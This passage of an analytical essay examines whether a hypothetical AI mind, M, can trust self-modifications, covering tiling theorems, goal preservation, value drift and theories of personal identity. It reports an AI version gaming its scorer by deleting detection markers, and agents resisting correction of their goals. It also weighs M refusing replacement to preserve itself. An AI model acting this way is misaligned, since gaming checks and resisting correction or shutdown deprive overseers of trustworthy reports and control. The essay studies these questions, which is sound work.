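M might instead settle for a high credence, rather than a proof, that its successor will reason well. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning.

Claims about one's own credences can still cause contradictions. Let H be the sentence "M's credence in H is below 0.5". If M knows its credence in H is 0.4, it can see that H is true and should be certain of it. If M knows its credence is 0.6, it can see that H is false and should give it no credence. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* that a mind can avoid the contradiction if it knows its own credences to any desired accuracy but never exactly. M can then have a credence of 0.5 in H but cannot tell whether the exact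 figure is slightly below 0.5. Demski and colleagues object that nobody could feasibly compute the probabilities in this system.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, is a method that a computer can run, though very slowly. It works like a stock market in mathematical statements. Each day the method sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share that pays $1 if a statement is true, and that price serves as its credence in the statement. The traders are simple computer programs, and the method must set prices so that no trader that risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

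This forces the prices to improve. Suppose nobody can find a pattern in the late decimal digits of π, but the method keeps charging $0.20 for shares in claims that a given digit is 7. A trader who sold one such share every day would collect $0.20 and pay out $0.10 on average, growing rich, so the price must eventually approach $0.10. According to the paper's abstract, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the method also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. Roughly, its present credence in a statement, conditional on its later credence exceeding 0.7, is at least 0.7. Otherwise a trader could buy shares now, on that condition, and sell them later at a profit. This resembles Reflection, but it applies to a reasoner that learns by thinking.

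The method's errors about its own later beliefs eventually shrink towards zero, but the theorem gives no date by which they will be small. The method could misjudge its later beliefs every day for the first trillion days and still satisfy the theorem. Demski and colleagues note that its early credences can be almost anything, and that it may be completely certain of something and later revise that belief, as long as such mistakes do not continue in a pattern that a simple program could exploit. M will choose on one particular day whether to accept the replacement, and it cannot learn from the theorem how good its judgement will be that day.

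The theorem is also about the same method's beliefs after it has run for longer. It would apply to M if M merely kept thinking, but M is considering changing how it thinks. M also could not easily use such a market for C, since shares in C would pay out only if some calculation could settle C.

### Agents with no reason to change themselves

Demski and colleagues instead say that one version of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if each version trusts the next to keep them, so that they repeat over time like tiles across a floor. An agent may trust its successor when it considers one list of possible modifications but not when it considers a longer one.

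Their theorems concern updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under this theory, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. Suppose a being that can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, the being asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45. Under the more usual theories, an agent that has seen heads should keep its money, so an agent following one of them would have wanted to modify itself before the toss. An updateless agent pays, so it has no such reason to modify itself.

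The first theorem assumes fairness, meaning that the value of a policy depends only on how it makes the agent behave. A fair world might penalise agents for walking east, but not for the programming language they are written in. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. Under fairness the two have equal value, so an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself.

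But an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later version of itself. Demski and colleagues therefore turn to Dai's original theory, in which the agent chooses separately for each situation and is unsure what it will do in the others. Such an agent can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, forgetting its first choice before it makes the second. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 90% sure that its other choice is red, red has an expected value of $4.50 and green only $1. It may therefore press red twice, and would do better if it could modify itself to make both choices together.

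The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action it recommends also looks at least as good as what the agent would do in that situation. Given fairness and this coordination assumption, an updateless agent that chooses one action at a time never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues complain that the result depends too heavily on the coordination assumption. In their words, the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

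In the third theorem, the agent must reason about how it decides. If the agent could rewire itself today to press green tomorrow, a more detailed fairness assumption makes rewiring worth the same as only pretending to rewire, supposing that the agent will press green anyway. This is worth no more than the best ordinary action today combined with the best button tomorrow. The agent knows that it will use its usual rule tomorrow, but not which button it will choose. If it expects the rule to do at least as well as the best combination, rewiring offers no advantage. The theorem also requires that the button that is best on its own tomorrow is also best in combination with today's action, and that each modification fixes only one future choice. The fourth theorem, an earlier version of the third, reaches the same conclusion by assuming that knowing one choice never changes which action is best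 elsewhere.

Demski and colleagues think this comes closer to what they want, because the agent does not need to foresee its later actions. But it has to estimate their value as accurately as if it had foreseen them. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. M could expect a later self to play well, but it had no grounds for such an exact estimate. Demski and colleagues describe all four results as mathematical sketches.

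M has two further reasons not to rely on these theorems. First, fairness leaves out the worry behind C. If M cares about surviving, two policies that look identical from outside can differ in value, because M may end under one of them. Second, the modifications in the theorems only fix which of its available actions the agent will take, whereas an upgrade should let M think of things it could not have thought of before.

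### Attempts to make the theorems more realistic

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to remove the requirement for exact estimates. It is an undated manuscript on the personal website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics, and shows no sign of peer review. Its first result is that if the agent underestimates the value of its future choice by up to ε, the agent's preference for modifying itself can be no greater than ε, because the other steps of the proof do not magnify the error. The manuscript then uses a theory of learning to argue that, under further assumptions, the average error falls towards zero.

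A small average error would help an agent that makes many decisions of similar importance, but it allows a few large mistakes. Suppose the agent's error is 1 in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on up to round 1,000,000, and zero in all the others. Its average error over the million rounds is 0.000007, yet it makes seven large mistakes. M could make one of these mistakes when it decides about abrupt replacement.

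One version of the result drops some of these further assumptions by having the agent repeatedly try every combination of ordinary actions. The agent never has to make an irreversible modification, because under fairness it can try the equivalent behaviour instead. This doesn't help M, which could imitate a replaced mind for years without learning whether it would survive being replaced.

Updateless agents also face the more basic problem of how far to trust their original opinions. An agent that starts with poor credences and keeps using them to judge its actions may commit itself to poor plans. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an entry Demski edited in May 2026, acknowledges that updateless agents in some senses do not learn, and describes an effort to let them change some of their probabilities. If M's case for C contains a mistake, a strictly updateless later self might find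 the mistake and still choose its plans by M's credence of 0.9. M would have made its successor predictable, but would also have prevented it from correcting M.

*Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says that Demski now focuses less on perfecting decision theory and more on modelling trust between reasoners that update their beliefs. He uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent progress in AI, and asks when the first should trust the second. This question is closer to M's problem than whether a reasoner should trust a slower or faster version of itself. *Seeking Collaborators*, an earlier outline of the research, mentions a limited tiling theorem for decision-making based on logical induction. A 2026 post, *what comes with cheap math*, suggests that the newer approach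 could partly explain when repeated self-improvement goes well.

### Checking each change

M could also avoid Löb's obstacle by requiring a proof for each change, rather than trying to approve all its successor's judgements at once. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), the computer scientist Nada Amin describes a design in which a program may propose changes to itself, but each proposal must come with a proof that it meets a stated requirement. A small, separate program called the gate checks the proof. Only the gate needs to be trustworthy, however clever or unreliable the part of the system that proposes changes may be.

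Amin's example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. A change may add new abilities, but the gate requires that it leave intact what the interpreter already does correctly. One proposal makes a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that "2 3 4" gives 24. The gate accepts this, because "1 + 2" still gives 3. It rejects a proposal to double every numerical result, because no proof could show that the old results would stay the same. The program can change the gate's requirement too, but only through another gate one level up.

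A gate like this could protect M's arithmetic and its ability to undo a step. It would be less suitable for M's judgement, because an upgrade that corrected M's mistakes would have to change some of its old answers, and a gate that required every old answer to stay the same would reject corrections as well as damage. M would need a requirement that permits good changes of mind and excludes bad ones. To state that requirement exactly, M would have to solve much of the problem it wanted the proof to solve.

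Christiano thinks that ordinary judgement and testing can provide most of the assurance a mind needs about its successor. In his view, a mind that shared our values and could estimate quantities as well as we can would judge the value of creating a successor as it judges anything else, without having to prove its own beliefs true. People have no axiom of self-trust either, and trust themselves only as far as experience has shown them to be trustworthy. They can treat their past opinions like a wise colleague's, as strong evidence that new considerations may outweigh. He adds that an earlier version of a system can watch its successor at work, and that few programming errors would secretly change a mind's aims while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended.

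Recent systems already improve themselves by testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program described in 2025, rewrites its own code and tests each new version on programming problems. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that would change itself only after proving that the change was useful. The 2025 system raised its score on one set of problems from 20% to 50%. In another experiment, the researchers scored versions on whether they avoided making up results for tests they had not run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect made-up results.

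Testing also requires many more trials when M needs great reliability. To be 95% confident that an upgrade fails less than once in 1,000 cases, M would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the situations the successor will face. Small risks also add up over many upgrades. If each upgrade has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious hidden fault, the chance of at least one such fault is about 1% after ten upgrades and 63% after 1,000. Christiano would reply that failures of related changes are highly correlated, so the total risk is smaller. He also expects far fewer than 1,000 important changes.

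M could use proofs for properties that it can state exactly and tests for the rest, though it would learn little about C from either.

### What a proof takes for granted

Demski's MATS profile acknowledges that nobody can prove absolute safety without making assumptions. A proof can show exactly which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but M would still have to decide whether to believe them.

Some proofs are therefore much more useful to M than others. M's credence that the replacement would interrupt its running is 0.95. If a proof lowered that to 0.01, M's credence in C would fall from 0.9 to about 0.01. A proof that the procedure copied every memory perfectly would leave M's credence in C at 0.9, unless M also believed that it would survive wherever its memories did.

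M could add that belief to its axioms and then prove that it would survive. Even if a machine checked every line of the proof, M would have no more reason to believe the axiom than before. M could just as easily assume that a mind ends whenever it stops running, and prove that it would not survive.

A proof also depends on M's present concepts. Weaver uses a single symbol for the event that the agent's goal is achieved. If M's goal is that "I" should continue, M might prove that its successor will pursue whatever this symbol represents. But if the successor replaces M's "I" with several concepts, the proof will not determine which of the things they describe it should preserve.

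Finally, the theorems apply to good and bad goals alike. Demski and colleagues show when an agent would have no reason to modify itself, given its current values. A mind that valued only its own speed could meet their conditions, and so could one that valued the welfare of others. Even if M could prove that its successor would keep M's goals, M would still have to decide whether those goals were worth keeping.

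## Whether present values should survive the increase in intelligence

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any intelligent agent will want to keep its goals, because it judges every option, including changing its goals, by the goals it has now. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist rewires it to enjoy burning them. If the agent could foresee this, it would try to prevent it, because the rewired version would destroy books, and the pleasure that version would take in burning them has no value under the agent's present goals.

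Goal preservation is an agent's tendency to resist changes to its goals, whether or not those goals are good. An agent that loved burning books would resist being changed into one that valued them. Omohundro allowed some exceptions, such as conflicts in which an agent gains an advantage by changing its goals. For example, a mind that visibly came to want revenge might be safer from attack.

### The chess player and the bug

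Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, made the argument precise and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, the agent chooses at each step both an ordinary action and the policy or goals it will use at the next step. It receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step. It discounts the future by a factor γ, so utility k steps from now counts for γᵏ times as much. With γ = 0.9, the maximum discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

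Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. Because of a bug, it can type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose ordinary play would earn it 0.5 per step, or 5 in total. If it used the command, it would stop trying to win and would earn only 0.1 per step, or 1 in total, by its original goals.

- A hedonistic agent evaluates each future step by the goals it will have then. It values the command at 10 and uses it.
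- An ignorant agent evaluates the future by its present goals but assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now. It expects 5 with or without the command, so it may use the command by accident.
- A realistic agent also uses its present goals, but it foresees how the command would change its play. It values the command at 1 and leaves it alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by its original goals. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, whereas the new theorem covers every optimal policy.

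The theorem requires the agent to optimise perfectly and to know how each modification will affect its later choices. It covers only the situations that the agent reaches. Neither the agent's utility nor its predictions about the world may depend on the modifications. This last condition, like the fairness assumption in the tiling theorems, excludes an M that cares about surviving the replacement. M also cannot foresee its later choices in the way the theorem requires.

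Everitt and colleagues also see problems with goal preservation. If designers give a realistic agent the wrong goals, it will resist having them corrected. If they intend its goals to change as it learns, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. Under the theorem, the chess player could still tamper with the program that reports its wins, since that would change its evidence but not its goals.

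### Small errors that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the assumption that the agent optimises perfectly. Their agent's choices may fall short of the best possible discounted total by up to a small amount, ε. They ask how much of the value still attainable at a later step, t, the agent's successor might lose.

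The answer follows from the discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ from the viewpoint of step 1. The agent can therefore accept a modification that will cost δ at step t as long as γᵗ⁻¹ × δ is no more than ε. The loss at step t can be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)),

where the second term is all the value there is to lose.

M's values can decay sooner if it gives less weight to the future. Suppose M has γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, so it starts within 0.01 of the maximum of 10. By step 23 its successor could be losing about 0.1, and by step 67 it could be losing everything. With γ = 0.99, losing everything would take more than 900 steps.

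Errors of knowledge don't grow in this way. Suppose M optimises perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. It can lose at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and this limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. If its probabilities for its next observation are wrong by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65 and again doesn't rise. M would never choose a change it judged worse, so it would pass its mistake on to its successors without adding to it, even if the mistake were a badly wrong value.

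These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every imperfect optimiser will do so badly. Their model has no outside overseers to correct the agent, and it lets the agent make any modification at any time. The loss also matters only if M cares about the distant future more than its discounting implies. If M really cared so little about step 67, it would have lost no more than 0.01 by its own measure. But M may discount only because it can't calculate that far ahead, and then the ruin of its later projects is a real loss to it.

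M could therefore lose its values without any version of it deciding to give them up. Because M prefers to improve in many small steps, its values could slip at many points, but it may notice the drift in time to undo it if it compares each version with the saved earlier ones.

### The case for letting values change

People often want their own wants to change. Someone who hopes to become less selfish would not think success had sabotaged their goals, even though they would then pursue different things. M might similarly suspect that its present values are those of a rather stupid mind, and that a more intelligent mind could find out what is worth wanting.

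Ideal-adviser theories give one account of what there is to find out. They hold that what is good for you is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of you would want for you. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him even though he doesn't want them. This adviser considers what he would want if he were in Lonnie's position, and need not want clear fluids for himself.

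In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposed a principle of epistemic deference, under which we should defer to a superintelligence's beliefs whenever feasible because they would probably be truer than ours on most topics. He applied this to the choice of goals for an advanced AI, arguing that people who built in their present moral convictions would also build in their moral errors, and might never be able to remove them.

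Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) relies more on what people already want. Suppose you choose box A because you think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knew this and cared about your wishes would give you B. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should do the same for humanity by acting on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would act only where those extrapolated wishes agree.

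He named three ways an extrapolation can go badly. Spread is unpredictability, where small differences in the process lead to very different wishes. Muddle is conflict among the wishes. Distance is the difficulty of explaining the result to the person whose wishes it is supposed to represent. The diamond example has almost no distance, since you would ask for box B as soon as someone told you the diamond was there. If M's extrapolated self wanted M to give up all its projects for reasons M couldn't follow, the distance would be very large.

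Under Bostrom's principle, M should accept its later self's opinion about what is worth wanting because that self is more likely to be right. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, M's present wishes also help decide which kind of later self counts. On this view, if an upgrade made M cleverer but crueller, M would have no reason to defer to its new wishes, because the upgrade would not have brought it closer to the mind it wished to be.

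### Whether an ideal adviser would still be on M's side

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that a single adviser could know enough to compare two lives properly, because this seems to require first-hand knowledge of what each is like. Part of what it is like to grow up in an Amish community may be not knowing what other lives are available, and an adviser who has lived those other lives can't have that experience. The adviser might live each life in turn, forgetting the others, and recall them all at the end. Sobel doubts that this would help, because remembering a life lived without knowledge of the alternatives is different from living it.

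A defender can reply that an adviser may know better without knowing everything. The better-informed Lonnie has to know about dehydration but doesn't need to know what it is like to be Amish. This reply works for many of M's smaller choices, but less well for abrupt replacement, where M wants to compare its present life with one it can barely imagine.

Sobel also objects that an adviser with vastly greater powers might look on our ordinary lives as we would look on life after severe brain damage, and might think we would be better off dead. M's later self could be kind, well informed and sincere, and still recommend that no mind as limited as M should continue. Railton's version of the theory relies on what the adviser would want if it were in M's position, but the adviser might find that prospect unbearable. M could insist on an adviser that shared M's attachment to its present life, but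 it would then be using its present values to choose the adviser, which the theory was supposed to let it avoid.

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), asks why the adviser's opinion should have authority over the person it advises. A timid man who learns first-hand what it is like to be bold will not stay exactly as timid as he was. By the time he has experienced every possible life, he may have a different character, and what he then wants may have little to do with what is good for the man he was. Rosati later suggested also requiring that the person, on ordinary reflection, approve the conditions under which the adviser forms its opinion. M could meet this requirement by choosing in advance the kinds of learning it is willing to be changed by. For example, it might accept evidence and argument but rule out any step that worked by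 adjusting its moods.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that there are many ways to idealise someone. M might study music for a century and then mathematics, or the other way round, and each resulting mind might be content with its own values and regret the other's. Both would know more than M. If M's true values are whatever its idealised self would want, there may be no fact about M that settles which of these selves counts. M could choose the self whose process it now likes best, but that choice would depend on M's present attitudes.

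Carlsmith still sees some use in imagining such selves. He pictures ghostly copies of himself that explore, argue with one another and report back. Where nearly all of them agree, he thinks their advice is worth having, much as Yudkowsky proposes looking for wishes that cohere. Where they disagree, he thinks a person must at some point decide what to stand for, and cannot discover the answer by consulting a better version of himself. M can therefore get excellent advice from its later self and still have to make part of the choice itself.

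### Whether values can be mistaken

Much of the two sides' apparent disagreement about loyalty to present goals is about whether values can be mistaken. Neither side denies that M can be wrong about the means to its ends, as Lonnie was about milk, but they disagree about whether M can be wrong about what it wants for its own sake.

Some philosophers hold that facts about what is worth wanting don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If they are right, M may value the wrong things, and preserving its values could be as foolish as preserving a false belief about chemistry. Others hold that values are just attitudes. In that case M's values can conflict with one another or rest on false beliefs about the world, but a more intelligent M would find no other kind of mistake in them. Ideal-adviser theories fall between these two views. They allow M's present wants to be mistaken, but only by the standard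 of what M itself would want after the right kind of reflection.

Even the first view doesn't establish that M should defer to its later self. Greater intelligence would have to help with finding the facts about value, and nobody can check whether it does in the way they can check predictions about chemistry. The later self might also find those facts and not care about them. According to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom defended in the same book, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, a mind could know that cruelty was wrong and remain cruel. M would then have reason to adopt that mind's opinions about value but not its desires.

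M's best action also depends on how it states its goals. Suppose that M's designer, before dying, made M promise to look after a garden. M has a credence of 0.7 that keeping the promise is worth 10 and 0.3 that it is worth nothing. M could instead do other work that is certainly worth 6. Without learning more, M should tend the garden, which has an expected value of 7. If M could first find out whether the promise still mattered, it would tend the garden if the promise mattered and do the other work if it didn't, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8.

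An M whose goal is to do whatever is most worth doing would therefore want an upgrade that could help it learn the truth about the promise. An M whose goal is simply that the garden should thrive would see the same upgrade as a 30% risk of neglect. Both are preserving their goals, but they disagree about the upgrade because the first M's goal allows that its opinions about value may be wrong. This also answers the problem that Everitt and colleagues raised about agents that stop themselves learning. M would resist learning that replaced its goal, but it would not resist learning how to achieve that goal.

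The first M must still account for the chance that the upgrade will corrupt it. If the probability of this is q, and a corrupted M would do nothing worthwhile, the upgrade is worth 8.8 × (1 − q). This is greater than 7 only if q is below about 0.2. A mind can therefore be quite open to correction and still refuse an upgrade that has a one in four chance of ruining its judgement.

### The neglected garden

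Suppose M takes one of its small steps and afterwards stops tending the garden. There are several things that might have happened.

The later self might have stopped keeping the promise because it discovered something, such as a letter from the designer releasing M from it. M would also have stopped if it had read the letter, so the change fits M's own values. A more contentious discovery would be an argument that promises to the dead bind only while keeping them serves something the dead cared about. M might accept this argument on hearing it, but whether the later self has discovered something or only been persuaded of it depends on whether values can be mistaken.

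The step might instead have changed only what M likes. The later self has read the same letters and considered the same arguments. It remembers the promise and understands what it meant to M. It doesn't claim that M was wrong, but promises to the dead no longer move it, and it would rather do mathematics.

Or the step might have damaged M. To save space, it compressed M's memories of making promises, so the later self can no longer tell a promise from a plan it once had. It drops the garden as it would drop any inconvenient plan. This differs from mere alteration because the later self has lost an ability it needs to apply any standard about promises, including one it still claims to hold.

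The later self might give the same explanation in all three cases, since a mind that has lost interest in something can usually find a reason. M therefore needs tests that don't rely on the explanation. If it can undo the step, it can hide the letters and take the step again. Suppose M initially considers the three possibilities equally likely. It expects the later self to keep tending the garden without the letters with probability 0.9 if the change was a discovery, 0.2 if it was an alteration and 0.1 if it was damage. If the later self does keep tending the garden, the probability of a discovery rises from one in three to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.75. If the later self neglects the garden, the probability falls to about 0.06.

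That test barely distinguishes alteration from damage, so M needs another. It could see how the later self treats its promises to the living, or ask that self to sort a list of past commitments into promises and plans. An altered self could sort them correctly even if it didn't care about the results, but a damaged one would make mistakes. M could also read the letters to itself before the upgrade. If it then gives up the garden, the letters were enough to change its mind without the upgrade.

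These tests show whether a reason produced the change and whether M's abilities survived it, but not which values are right. If the reason is an argument too long or too strange for M to follow, M can establish that the argument made the difference, but not that it was a good one. If the tests reveal a mere alteration, M still has to decide how much it minds. It might treat the loss of the garden as a betrayal, or accept some drift, as people do when they make plans that allow for their taste in music to change.

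### Goals stated in concepts the later self abandons

The terms of M's goal may turn out not to match reality, which is called an ontological crisis. A later self can then be determined to keep the goal but unsure what it now requires. Peter de Blanc studied this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), for agents that replace their model of the world with a better one.

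The theorem about realistic agents avoids this difficulty because Everitt and colleagues define goals as utility functions over sequences of actions and observations, which every version of the agent describes in the same way. M's goals, however, are about friends, promises and its own survival, and its concepts of these may not last as its awareness grows.

De Blanc proposes that the agent translate its goal by pairing states in the new model with states in the old one, so that the same actions have similar effects in both. A new state can match several old states to different degrees, and its value is the average of theirs, weighted by how well it matches each.

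Suppose the later self's model includes a state in which M's run of thought stops while its memories and projects continue elsewhere. M's old model had only two states, "M ends", which M valued at 0, and "M survives the replacement", which M valued at 50. If the new state matches the first with weight 0.7 and the second with weight 0.3, its value is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 50 = 15.

This gives the later self something definite to work with, but the weights come from how the states behave, and M may have cared about something else. The new state should have the value 0 if M feared only the end of its run of thought, and 50 if M cared only about its memories and projects. In either case 15 would be wrong, and the matching procedure cannot detect the error. De Blanc worked through small examples and presented his method as a possible approach, not a complete solution.

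M's written list of what it fears losing would help here, especially if M added examples of cases it would find satisfactory or dreadful. A later self with different concepts could then check its translation of M's goals against the examples. But it would still need to care about getting the translation right, and it would have to extend the goals to cases M never considered. Goal preservation can make it care, but extending the goals requires judgement, so M would again be relying on the judgement of its later self.

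### Refusing to improve until the values are safe

If M can't be sure that its values will survive, it may have reason not to upgrade at all. The legal scholar Peter Salib reaches this conclusion about AI systems in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). Forecasts of AI risk commonly assume that a system able to improve itself would do so, because greater capability helps with almost any goal. Salib replies that an improved system would threaten its original in the same way that a more capable AI could threaten people, because it might have different goals and would be better at achieving them. He uses words such as "fear" and "want" to describe how such systems would act, without assuming that they have feelings.

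Copying a goal into a more capable system is hard. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable one and gives it the same instruction. If the instruction rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the first AI has created a competitor for steel. It could instead arrange for both to share one measure of success. But Salib points out that a trained system may not pursue the measure its designers used to train it. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in an environment that had fewer keys than chests. When they moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, including the useless ones, before opening the last chest, apparently because it had learned to value keys.

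Similarly, the first paper-clip maker may have learned to value bending metal, and its successor may learn to value casting it. The successor would make more clips but would still fail by the first AI's standards. The first AI couldn't simply copy its love of bending into its successor, because what it learned is spread across billions of numerical parameters that neither it nor human researchers can interpret.

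Salib then argues from the order in which AIs are likely to gain three abilities: recognising the danger of self-improvement, improving themselves, and aligning an improved version with their own goals. He thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of these and alignment the hardest. If so, for a time AIs will be able to improve themselves but have good reason not to. He predicts that, if the choice were left to AIs, progress would level off for a while near the human level. Competition might push them to improve themselves anyway, but he thinks they could cooperate to hold back more easily than people can.

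M is in this position because it can improve itself, recognises the danger, and has no reliable way to pass on its values. But like Omohundro, Salib judges the successor entirely by the original's present goals. An M that wanted to do whatever was most worth doing would not count every change of opinion as a failure of alignment. It would share Salib's worry about corruption, but it would also have a reason not to wait, because in the meantime it would keep acting on any mistaken values it now has.

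Some improvements also seem to carry little of this risk. Faster processors running the same program would mostly let M reach the same conclusions sooner. More memory or a built-in calculator would extend its abilities without retraining the parts that determine what it wants. Salib accepts that faster hardware is "relatively limited and low-risk", but adds that very large increases in speed could still change a mind's priorities. If M ran a thousand times faster, an hour's conversation with a friend who had not been upgraded would seem to last about six weeks. M might stop seeking such conversations, and in time stop valuing them, even though nobody had edited its goals.

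A moderate increase in speed that M can reverse would still be much safer than retraining, and it would give M more time to study its values and learn how to pass them on. Salib's argument is therefore a better reason for M to order its upgrades carefully than to refuse them all. A mind with one simple, explicit goal can check that its successor shares it, but M has many attachments to check and so has more reason to wait.

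*What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which Ramez Naam, a technology writer, let existing AI models edit the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model he tested added rules to make itself more honest and more diligent in protecting people from harm. Each also added rules that put the wellbeing of users and society above that of the company that created it. Naam calls the result surprisingly positive.

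The edits, however, are evidence about what these models approve of at their present level of ability, since editing a document does not make a model more intelligent. A model that already favours honesty can be expected to favour a stricter rule about it, so the edits fit goal preservation at least as well as moral discovery. A much more intelligent successor might read the same rules differently, or see no reason to keep them.

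## Whether worries about survival could turn out to be mistaken

M might pass on all its values and still not survive, because another mind could hold the same values just as firmly. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin with the same kinds of thoughts and experiences as his own. If someone killed Chalmers, he still wouldn't survive as the twin. So M can't show that C is false just by showing that the replacement would produce a mind very like its own.

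Most of the arguments relevant to C were written about mind uploading, the imagined transfer of a person from a brain to a computer.

### What the main theories imply for C

On biological theories, a person survives as long as their organism, or at least their brain, survives. M may not be an organism, but Eric Olson's argument in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* would also apply to a machine. He holds that people are material things, and that a material thing can change all its parts over time but not all at once. If you telegraph a description of a shoe, someone can use it to make another shoe, but the first one stays where it was.

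On psychological theories of survival, a later person is you if their memories, intentions and other mental states come from yours in the right way. But if a machine uploaded you to two computers, both uploads would have an equal claim to be you, and they can't both be you, since they are not each other. The usual repair is to say that you survive only if exactly one later person inherits your mental states in this way. Olson points out that, under this rule, if Martians secretly scanned your brain tonight and built a second mind from the scan, you would cease to exist even though nothing had happened to your brain.

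Closest-continuer theories avoid this by identifying you with whichever later being is most closely related to you. If the original survives alongside a copy, then the original is you and the copy is not. But this means that whether an upload is you depends on whether someone else is still alive.

Derek Parfit also thought that personal identity consists in continuities of this kind, but he concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. He argued that if having one upload is as good as ordinary survival, having a second can't make the result as bad as death. On his view, you would have what matters even if neither upload was you.

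| Theory | Small steps | Abrupt replacement on new hardware | Copying M while M keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or material | M survives if enough old parts remain at each step | M ends | M survives as the original |
| Psychological, no branching | M survives if each stage is closely connected to the next | M survives if enough of its mental life carries over | M ends, because two minds continue it |
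| Closest-continuer | M survives if each stage is close enough to the last | M survives if the new mind is close enough | M survives as the original |
| Parfit's | Each stage has most of what matters to the one before | The new mind has as much of what matters as carries over | Both minds have what matters, even if neither is M |

If the procedure rewrote M's program on its old machine, M would have survived according to the material theories, though perhaps with nothing left of its character.

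M's own case for C, however, rested on its 0.95 credence that it would not survive a complete break in its running. *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007) defends a similar view, that a self lasts only while its stream of consciousness is unbroken. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's activity stops, and the paper accepts that the person who wakes up is somebody new with the patient's memories. The other theories imply that the patient survives, because the same brain restarts with the same memories. M's 0.95 therefore looks too high unless M has a special reason to side with the minority view.

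New hardware would give M another reason to believe C. Suppose M gives a credence of 0.5 to material theories on which new hardware would end it, 0.2 to the view that any break would end it, and 0.3 to theories on which it would survive. Its credence in C is then 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.69. To keep a credence of 0.9 in C, M must give no more than about 0.1 to the theories on which it would survive. That is very confident for a disputed question. In a 2009 survey cited by Chalmers, professional philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person and rebuilds them from new matter, and 38% accepted or leaned towards calling this survival, while 31% accepted or leaned towards calling it death.

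Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that sending information can preserve a mind only if a mind is more like a novel than a painting. A novel survives the burning of its manuscript if somebody has a copy, but a painting doesn't survive in even a perfect copy. He adds that the leading theories of identity treat each mind as a particular thing, like the painting. Olson rejects the comparison with a novel, arguing that people change and think and an abstract pattern can do neither. Even if M is like a novel, an upgrade would revise it heavily, and M would have to decide how much revision it could undergo and still be the same mind.

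### Gradual and instant replacement

Chalmers argues for survival by imagining that surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. After 100 months, none of the original brain is left. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him, and if he survives each one, he survives the whole series. Someone who thinks one of the operations is fatal can imagine smaller ones, down to single neurons. If replacing one neuron could kill a person, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing people without anyone noticing. Chalmers adds that the man could stay conscious throughout, in which case a single stream of consciousness would connect the first month to the last.

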